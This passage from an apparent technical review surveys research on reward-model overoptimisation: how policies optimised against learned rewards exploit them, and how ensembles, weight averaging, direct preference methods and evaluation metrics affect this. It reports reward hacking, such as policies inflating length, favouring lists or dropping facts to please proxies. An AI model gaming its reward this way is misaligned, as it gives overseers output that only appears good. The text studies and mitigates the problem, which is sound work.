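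This rule gives the point where extra optimisation stops helping, which is different from the point where it starts to do harm. The theory assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response by its average true reward given all the labels. Under any policy that uses only those labels, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward, so optimisation has no proxy-gold gap to exploit. Exceeding the budget therefore adds KL without improving or reducing the expected true reward. The decline in Gao's curves must come from something the theory leaves out, most obviously that a trained reward model doesn't discount its scores for uncertainty in this ideal way.

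### How much of the ceiling is reachable

An upper bound could be far higher than any policy can reach, so Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy with a guaranteed minimum gain. They use the M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of the set. The policy draws a random sample of up to eᴷ relevant responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. This form of best-of-n gains at least a fixed fraction of σ√(min(K, log(p√(2M)))), provided that p√(2M) is at least 4 and the stock of responses is large enough.

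With p = 1 and no limit on KL, 600 comparisons are enough to rank 35 responses, the best of which averages 2.1σ above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, the designer can rank 775, and the best averages 3.2σ. These figures are well below the ceilings of 3.8σ and 5.2σ, though they grow by about half, somewhat faster than the ceilings do. The upper bound puts the useful KL for 300,000 comparisons at 13.3 nats, but this construction gains nothing from more than about 6.7. The theory is therefore a much better guide to how the budget should grow than to how large it should be.

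Aouad and colleagues prove that the same law holds, with a smaller constant, when labels are noisy, meaning that the better response wins with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. In this case, their policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The proof is very conservative about ranking errors. If a response whose reward is one σ higher wins 73% of the time, the proof's allowance for reward lost to ranking errors falls below 0.1σ only after more than 10⁷⁷ comparisons. Real losses are presumably far smaller, but the theorem gives no practical estimate of how much extra data noisy labels require.

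### The experiment

To test the law on language models, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 English prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The base policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the researchers divided these into 300 pairs. In their rebuilt version of Gao's set-up, the gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs. The researchers then trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, in a single pass over the data.

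They evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They applied best-of-n over a grid of values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They also tried *exponential tilting*, which reweights responses by exp(β × proxy score) as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. For the two smaller proxies, they repeated everything with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's preference.

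They fitted the recorded peaks with a + b√(log M), where a and b are free coefficients. The R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) was 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels and 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy ones. Best-of-n and tilting gave nearly the same results. The data clearly rule out much faster growth. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a fit proportional to √M had an R² of 0.80, and one proportional to M had an R² of 0.57.

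The evidence for the square root is weaker. In that same setting, log M has an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for √(log M), and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The square-root form fits better for the larger proxies, and with noiseless labels the difference is statistically significant. But the two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M. If the peaks followed √(log M) exactly, a fit with log M at the same ten dataset sizes would still have an R² of 0.998. Extrapolating from 300,000 to 15 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further improvement about 50% as large as the improvement from 600 to 300,000, and log M predicts about 63%. Both predict steeply diminishing returns, which is probably what matters most to someone deciding how many labels to buy.

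### What else could produce the curve

As M increased, so did the number of prompts and the number of training updates. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao found that repeated passes over the same comparisons didn't help, which suggests that extra updates alone do little, but this may not hold for a reward model trained for only one update.

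The theory also doesn't match the experiment, because it assumes that a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. Under this assumption, if the designer compares M separate pairs, as in the experiment, every winner looks equally good, and choosing one gains only 0.56σ however large M is. The predicted gain is zero for the evaluation responses, because none of them occurs in the training data. But the proxies improved with more data, so they must have generalised from the training responses to new ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar independence assumption when they calculate how many bits a safe objective needs, and they acknowledge that it rules out this kind of generalisation.

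The theory might still apply if "response" means a type of answer that recurs across prompts, such as a worked example or a polite refusal, because separate pairs of texts could then compare the same types many times. But it isn't obvious how to count such types or what p would be, so the experiment supports the shape of the law more than the explanation for it.

Another difficulty is that the range of n ends at about 8 nats. If p were 1, the data ceiling would pass 8 nats at only about 1,500 comparisons. For every larger dataset, the KL ceiling of 4σ, which doesn't depend on M, would apply instead. The growth that Aouad and colleagues measured beyond that size would then have to be growth towards a fixed ceiling. The data ceiling would remain the lower one all the way to 300,000 comparisons only if p were below about 0.5%.

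The recorded peak is also only the highest gold reward on a grid that ends at n = 8,192. If gold reward is still rising there, the true peak is higher. The theory suggests that this is most likely for the largest datasets, which can support the most optimisation pressure. Cutting off their curves would make returns to data appear to diminish faster than they do, and would favour √(log M) over log M. Tilting can't show whether gold reward would keep rising, because it reweights the same 8,192 responses and so can't exceed about 9 nats.

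The experiment did not train a policy, so the rule for the KL budget remains untested in reinforcement learning, where a policy can produce text that the base policy would almost never write. It also used simulated labels instead of human ones. The rate of label noise is realistic, close to the disagreement that Bai and colleagues found between their researchers and crowdworkers. But the simulated errors are independent, so they average out as the dataset grows. If human labellers consistently favour long answers more than they should, more comparisons will only teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

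## Comparing reward-learning methods under equal pressure

A developer who has fixed the reward model's size and the labelling budget can still choose how to learn the reward. They can train several reward models and combine their scores, or skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Papers that propose such methods usually claim that their method resists overoptimisation better than the standard pipeline. These claims are hard to judge because which of two methods is better can depend on the optimisation pressure.

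Suppose two methods follow the reinforcement learning law from Gao's experiments, R = d(a − b log d). Method A has a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, and method B has a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. These coefficients are invented for the example.

| KL (nats) | True gain, method A | True gain, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 (peak) | 1.36 |
| 12.2 | 1.57 | 1.40 (peak) |
| 20 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
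| 100 | −1.82 | −0.21 |

A would look better in a comparison at 10 nats, and B in one at 50 nats. A is the better choice for a developer who can find the turning point and stop there, and B for one who can't. A comparison is useful to both developers only if it reports the turning point, the reward reached there and the loss beyond it.

### What has to be equal

A fair test of two reward-learning methods uses the same base policy, optimiser and preference data for both, and measures optimisation pressure on a common scale.

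Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to compare reward models at equal KL because, apart from ties, the KL depends only on n. In reinforcement learning, the KL is an outcome of training, so equal numbers of steps don't guarantee equal KL. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues found that policies improved more slowly against their largest reward models, so they trained those policies for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000.

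Equal KL penalties don't guarantee equal pressure. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best achievable policy as doubling the penalty, so a method that compresses the scores keeps the policy closer to the base policy. Plotting true reward against the KL each policy actually reached corrects for this.

Researchers must also calculate KL in the same way for each method. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues estimate it as half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is accurate only for small changes. If the log-ratio were 10 for every output, the KL would be 10 nats, but the estimate would be 50. Their curves run to 150 on this scale, which can't be read as 150 nats.

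Researchers can trace the curve either by following a single training run as its KL grows or by training a separate policy for each penalty strength. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained separate policies, each roughly to convergence, because a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have the highest reward available at its KL. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping and a KL penalty each gave the same gold score at a given KL, so the tracing method may matter more for the proxy-gold gap than for the turning point.

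Chance differences between reward models also complicate comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models of 44 million parameters with identical data and settings. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Under best-of-n, some of the five overoptimised and others did not. Validation loss, the error on held-out comparisons, did not predict which. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did. With only five models and small differences in loss, this doesn't prove that validation loss is uninformative in general. But it does show that a test with one reward model per method may mostly measure luck, and that a developer can't rely on the loss to pick out a lucky model. The fair baseline for an ensemble is therefore the average result of its members, which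 Coste's team used.

### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same output. Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the scores. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when the penalty is half the variance.

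| Answer | Scores from five members | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hack that fools one member | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hack that fools all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the first hack above the sound answer, because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The two cautious rules reject the first hack, but no rule rejects the second.

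Worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, can fail because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member scored every response to a prompt five points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum, and the other members would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term in training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

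Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao's set-up with public models. The base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiments once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five members.

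The best-of-n experiments with the 44-million-parameter proxies went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. At that point, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single-model average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The improvement was probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because a percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero lies. With noisy labels, answers chosen by ensembles beat those chosen by single models about 58% of the time.

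Neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimisation in this range, but the mean did when labels were noisy. At n = 12,500, the mean's win rate against single models was 57.8%, compared with 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. These differences are smaller than the spread across the five single models, which was about one point. Judged only by these final scores, the three rules would look equivalent, even though performance with the mean had already begun to decline.

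The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. With a small penalty coefficient of 0.01, they removed it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. When the researchers extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles stayed close to their best scores. For the main curves, the researchers chose the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

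With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the mean minus the variance penalty. This supports the explanation that optimising the mean lets a policy drift towards outputs that only some members overrate.

Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger. At 1.3 billion parameters, best-of-n with the variance penalty beat single models 74% of the time. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Coste and colleagues published whole curves for their main comparisons, but their sweeps over data size, ensemble size and penalty strength mostly show final scores at a fixed training budget, so they don't show how the turning point moved.

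### Errors that every member shares

All five members of Coste's ensembles started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues asked how much this limits an ensemble. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

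On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models from the same pretraining run as the one choosing also rated its choices higher than models from other runs did. Bai and colleagues check for overoptimisation by training a policy on one reward model and scoring it with a second, trained on a separate split of the data. Both reward models came from the same pretraining, so this check probably understates overoptimisation.

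An ensemble of models from different pretraining runs should then be more robust than one whose members differ only in fine-tuning, and it was. On Reddit summaries with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-n with a mean of five separately pretrained models beat the base policy on 90% of prompts, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. An ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning won on 87.3%, and the average single model on 85.3%. The largest n was 64, or about 3.2 nats, so this part of the experiment tested only light pressure.

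Reinforcement learning reached much higher KL, and the judge's score then often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single models, and also in many cases with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members were pretrained separately, it happened only at the smallest model size. A second judge, a PaLM 2 language model that had never seen the preference data, showed more decline than the T5 judge. This suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the proxies shares some of their errors and makes every method look more robust than it is.

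Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy wrote roughly half of its responses as lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they shared with the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped their numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes, because all its members rewarded them.

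Ensemble members tend to disagree about outputs that are hard to classify on the training data, but optimisation can push the policy far from that data, into regions where they all extrapolate in the same direction. A variance penalty can be weak there. Suppose five reward models have each learned to add points for length, at 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per hundred words. For an answer of L hundred words, the mean score is L and the variance is 0.005L². With a penalty of half the variance, the combined score is L − 0.0025L², which rises until L = 200, or 20,000 words. The worst-case score is 0.9L, which increases with length without limit.

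The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they use different standards of quality. In Coste's experiments, the gold model both labels the data and defines the true reward, so any bias it has toward length or lists counts as real quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, an external judge and direct inspection of the text, all of which can expose a bias in the labels. They also published full curves of reward against KL. Their evidence is the better guide to deployed systems, but it doesn't contradict Coste's finding that ensembles suppress errors specific to one member.

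### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models runs all five on every output. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less computation. In some, the members share one network but have separate scoring layers. In others, each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed network. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking. This fits Eisenstein's result, since separate adapters allow the members to differ more.

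Weight averaging takes even less compute. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, fine-tunes several reward models and averages each parameter across them. The resulting network takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. If the models differed only in a linear scoring layer, the averaged network's score would equal the mean of their scores. In a deep network, the score isn't a linear function of the weights, so averaging weights and averaging scores give different results.

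The averaged network returns only one score, so training can't penalise disagreement between members or use their lowest score. Averaging also requires the members' parameters to correspond to one another, which is generally not the case for networks pretrained from different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on weight averaging has covered only members with the same pretraining, and these members make the most similar errors.

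*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) tested WARM by averaging three checkpoints saved after successive passes over the training data. Across four base models, average accuracy on six preference datasets rose by between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points. Adding an instruction to judge the response raised accuracy by a further 3.6 to 4.8 points. Checkpoints from one run probably differ less than models from separate runs, so this may not be a demanding test of WARM. It also measured only accuracy on held-out pairs, not performance during or after optimisation.

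Xue's own method, PIRA, averages scores instead of weights. It scores each response under up to six differently worded instructions. For each instruction, it averages up to 12 passes through the scoring layer, each with a different share of that layer's units randomly switched off. The 12 passes add about 7% to the running time, but using six instructions multiplies the computation by six.

In reinforcement learning with a larger gold model, the gold reward rose and then fell under an ordinary reward model, but kept rising under PIRA. Xue published the full curves, but plotted them against training time. Over training, KL rose sharply under the ordinary reward model and stayed bounded under PIRA. The PIRA policy may have avoided a decline because its reward was more robust, or because its KL never got high enough for the decline to begin. Plotting gold reward against KL would help to separate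 these explanations.

### Training on preferences directly

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) has no separate reward model. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results. Turning this around gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

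The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers one response to another, then trains the policy to predict the labelled preferences. The policy serves as its own reward model, and training needs neither new samples nor reinforcement learning.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation occurs even in methods without a proxy to exploit. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, giving 63 configurations in all. They measured pressure as the KL divergence between the trained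 policy and its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. When the KL constraint was weak, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. IPO policies reached lower KL at the same β and were less prone to decline. The smallest policy reached much higher KL than the others under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Gao found that policy size hardly affected the turning point, but that larger reward models were more robust. The second finding seems more relevant here, because in a direct method a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

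Gao's reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not determine its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this by arguing that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Their smallest example has three possible responses and two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two responses equal probability, so it does not distinguish a policy that splits everything between them from one that gives each almost no probability and puts nearly everything on the third response, which no labeller saw. In a direct method this gap is in the policy itself, whereas a similar gap in a reward model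 does harm only once reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the responses it misjudges.

Correcting for length, a known bias, did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter policy from overoptimising, and at low KL the corrected version did worse than the uncorrected one. Rafailov and colleagues published whole curves, including four checkpoints within each run, but they did not also train policies by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether performance starts to fall earlier or later with direct methods than with the standard pipeline. Even a side-by-side plot would be hard to interpret, as it is for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because different training methods can change the policy in different ways for the same KL.

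### Updating the reward model with the policy

Bai and colleagues kept their reward model up to date by collecting new human labels every week. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels.

R2M gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the internal activations that the policy computes for a response. An added attention layer extracts information from them and mixes it into the representation that the reward model uses to calculate its score. This information has no weight at the start of training, and its share rises to at most 30% or 40%. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt, treats them as preferred and rejected, and trains the attention and scoring layers on that pair. A second loss term spreads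 out the scores within each group of responses, since they tend to bunch together late in training. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so these updates need little compute.

Adding R2M to RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 28.4% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised a smaller policy's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 25.4%, so the benefit depends on what the hidden states contain. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, helped a little in dialogue but reduced the summarisation win rate to 66.9%, so frequent updates are evidently not beneficial in themselves.

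It is less clear whether R2M moves the turning point. Huang and colleagues plot training reward and KL over time but report quality only at the end of training. They found that policies trained with R2M moved further from the base policy and scored better than policies trained without it, and they interpret this as resistance to overoptimisation. That may be right, but if the ordinary policy was still improving when training stopped, a method that only moved the policy faster would also have scored better. R2M's higher training reward can't show which explanation is correct, because the reward model was also changing during training, under a loss that spreads its scores. The paper proves a smaller upper bound on reward error for R2M than for a fixed reward model, but the actual error could still be larger.

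A further concern is that R2M's labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model scores a hack highest, R2M labels it as the preferred response and trains the reward model to favour it more. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis, and one of Huang's results counts somewhat against it. After training, the reward model picked the preferred response in 77% to 79% of held-out pairs, compared with 72% for the original. But those pairs came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset labelled by an AI system, whereas the blind spots that matter would be in the optimised policy's outputs.

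Another recent approach has the reward model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Xue notes that such models make better use of a language model's abilities and need fewer labels, but are slow because they must generate text for every judgement. Raychev and colleagues published whole curves for policies trained against such judges, with training steps instead of KL on the horizontal axis. Their results include a real example of the crossing in the opening table. The policy trained against the specially trained judge peaked higher than the one trained against the off-the-shelf judge, but later fell below it.

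## Predicting robustness without running the optimisation

Tracing a full curve of true reward against optimisation pressure takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500,000 model calls for a single reward model, which had to score 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. A developer choosing among a dozen reward models would like a test that takes less computation and ranks them in the same order.

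The usual test is *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in a fixed set for which the reward model scores the better answer above the worse answer to the same prompt. RewardBench, a widely used set, has about 3,000 pairs, so testing a reward model on it takes only about 6,000 calls. But Coste's team had already found that error on held-out comparisons could not be used to predict which of five near-identical reward models would overoptimise. Gans's proxy ranks 92% of pairs correctly and still fails completely when optimised against.

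### One number for a whole curve

Kim and colleagues first reduce the curve to a single number, so that they can check cheap tests against it. They apply best-of-n with increasing n and fit Gao's best-of-n law to the gold reward and to the proxy reward. This gives two curves, f for gold and g for proxy, both functions of x, the square root of the KL. The *degree of overoptimisation*, γ (gamma), is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

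γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Both integrals run from zero to the largest distance in the experiment. A gamma of zero means that the proxy reward's gains matched the gold reward's gains over that whole range.

The experiments used mathematics problems, where the correctness of the chosen answer can serve as the true reward. They measured gamma for 14 public reward models and two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with n up to 1,024, or 5.93 nats. For the policy specialised in mathematics, gamma ranged from 0.42 to 0.99.

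Reward models with a lower gamma also produced better results, both under best-of-64 and after PPO training, where gamma accounted for more than 70% of the variation. The best-of-64 result on the same 500 problems is weak evidence, because it is practically a point on the gold curve used to calculate gamma. The PPO result is more informative, but it shows only how good the policies were at the end of training, not when any of them began to decline.

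### Which answer pairs predict gamma

Kim and colleagues then built 16 test sets from the same mathematics problems and measured how well a reward model's score on each set predicted the model's gamma. The table shows eight of these sets, with results for the mathematics policy. The last column gives r², the squared correlation.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | What counts as a success | r² with gamma |
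|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | correct answer scores higher | 0.03 |
| 1, written by a person | 1, from a random model | correct answer scores higher | 0.25 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | correct answer scores higher | 0.18 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | correct answer scores higher | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | correct answer beats all nine | 0.94 |
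| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | share of the nine pairs | 0.41 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | share of the nine pairs | 0.89 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | every correct answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 |

The top row is the mathematics part of RewardBench, and scores on it predict almost nothing about robustness. Its correct solutions were written by people, skip steps and average 219 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while its wrong ones were written by machines and average 407. A reward model can therefore score well on style alone. One small OpenAssistant model ranked 95% of these pairs correctly. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, the same model ranked only 20% correctly, and under best-of-64 it led to the worst results of all 14 models.

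Replacing only the human-written answers or only the GPT-4 answers helps little, because the two still differ in style. With both replaced, r² rises to 0.82. Using more answers per problem raises r² further, provided they come from different models, since three restylings of the same answer add little variety. Using more answers makes sense for predicting best-of-n, because one overrated wrong answer among a thousand is enough to do damage, and a test with a single wrong answer per problem will usually miss it.

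The test set that agreed most closely with gamma did not best predict the results of reinforcement learning. One whose r² with gamma was close to 0.9 had an r² of 0.74 with the results of PPO, while another reached more than 0.83. Gamma comes from best-of-n, which depends only on which answer ranks first, and the all-or-nothing tests check whether the correct answer does. PPO learns from every answer it samples, so a test that gives credit for each correctly ranked pair may predict its results better. Kim and colleagues interpret the mismatch as an example of Goodhart's law and recommend using gamma to check benchmarks rather than as their target. The difference could also be partly noise. They ran PPO with only nine or ten reward models per policy, and the trained policies' scores all fell within about four percentage points of one another. On 500 problems, the sampling error of a single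 score is about two points, so the order of the best test sets is fairly uncertain.

### A small gap can hide an early turning point

Gamma measures the proxy-gold gap, which is only one sense of robustness. Suppose the gold reward follows x(1 − 0.2x) and the proxy reward x(1 − 0.05x), up to the 5.93 nats of Kim's experiment, where x is about 2.44. The area between the curves is 0.72 and the area under the gold curve is 2.00, so gamma is 0.36. But the gold reward peaks at x = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, so optimisation increases the gold reward throughout the experiment's range.

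Suppose a second reward model has a gold curve of x(1 − 0.25x) and a proxy curve of x(1 − 0.2x). Its gamma is only 0.14, but its gold reward starts falling at 4 nats and is lower than the first model's at every distance. A developer who chose by gamma would pick the worse reward model, because its scores overstate the gold reward by less.

Gamma also depends on how researchers put the two rewards on a common scale. It shares this weakness with every measure of the gap.

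### Low error, high regret

Another quantity worth predicting is *regret*, the true reward that is lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for a fixed KL budget:

regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst)

Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest expected true rewards that a policy can reach within the budget, and "achieved" is the optimised policy's expected true reward. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

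Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Gans's example with three outputs shows how this can happen. His proxy misranks only pairs that contain the hack, so making the hack rarer improves the proxy's accuracy without changing which output it ranks highest.

| Base probability of the hack | Pairs ranked correctly | KL of a policy that returns only the hack (nats) | Regret of that policy |
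|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 3.9 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 99.2% | 6.2 | 1 |
| 0.0002 | 99.9% | 8.5 | 1 |

Lower error helps, because each tenfold reduction in the hack's frequency adds 2.3 nats to the pressure needed to reach it. But if the pressure is unlimited, only zero error rules out the worst outcome in this example.

### Equal accuracy, unequal outcomes

Wen and colleagues measured how well accuracy predicts regret in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. True regret is hard to compute, so for each pair they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and recorded what fraction of the gold-optimised policy's gain the proxy-optimised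 policy achieved.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy is clearly informative, but reward models with nearly the same accuracy often gave quite different results. The team also ranked the nine proxies by how well they did and averaged one divided by the most accurate proxy's rank. This average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor and about 0.31 for a random choice.

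Accuracy would settle the matter in the normally distributed case of regressional Goodhart, because it would fix the share of the proxy's gain that is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but a standard result about normal distributions also gives a formula:

real share = sin²( π × (accuracy − ½) )

If the noise is independent, an accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that about 90% is real. The true reward also never declines in this case, but Wen's results did not fit that pattern. When the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly declined as n grew. When it was the model trained on 15% flipped labels, the gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. So something other than independent noise caused the decline, and measuring accuracy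 did not reveal it.

The choice of test pairs mattered here too. The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO moved the policy further, into a range where the reward function mostly had to tell good answers apart. A test set therefore needs answers about as good as those the policy will be producing when the developer intends to stop optimising.

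Wen's team also found that more answers per prompt helped, but far less than in Kim's experiment. Going from two answers to five raised the rank correlation from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for PPO. This may be because Wen's reward models differ only in how many wrong labels were in their training data, while Kim's come from many developers and probably have different biases about length and style, which can raise scores on a badly chosen test set.

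### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the consequences in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Suppose two reward models rank every answer correctly and both score gibberish at −1. The first gives a good answer 0.9 and a mediocre answer 0.1, while the second gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Suppose also that the policy writes good and mediocre answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Each training step makes an answer more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If each answer has its own adjustable weight and there is no KL penalty, raising the share of good answers from 50% to 90% takes 40 times as long with the second reward model.

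The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the outputs the policy actually produces. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. The second reward model in the example, for instance, gives the common outputs very different scores if the policy still writes gibberish half the time.

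To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, with a large public reward model as the true reward. They put all the scores on a common scale so that multiplying a reward by a constant could not remove the effect. One artificial reward model kept the true reward's ranking exactly but squeezed the scores together. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on ordinary proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of those proxies even did better than training on the true reward.

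After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and including the artificial one was bound to make accuracy look like a poor predictor.

This result concerns speed more than robustness. With enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and in some cases fell. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL. A developer with a small training budget should care a good deal about variance, while one who plans to optimise hard has more reason to care about accuracy. Under best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

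Accuracy on other models' answers was a poor substitute for accuracy on the policy's own. A reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy, and such reward models tended to lead to reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. Their reward models all had the same training data apart from the flipped labels, so the gap between accuracy on other models' answers and accuracy on the policy's own was less likely to vary between them.

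### Altering the inputs

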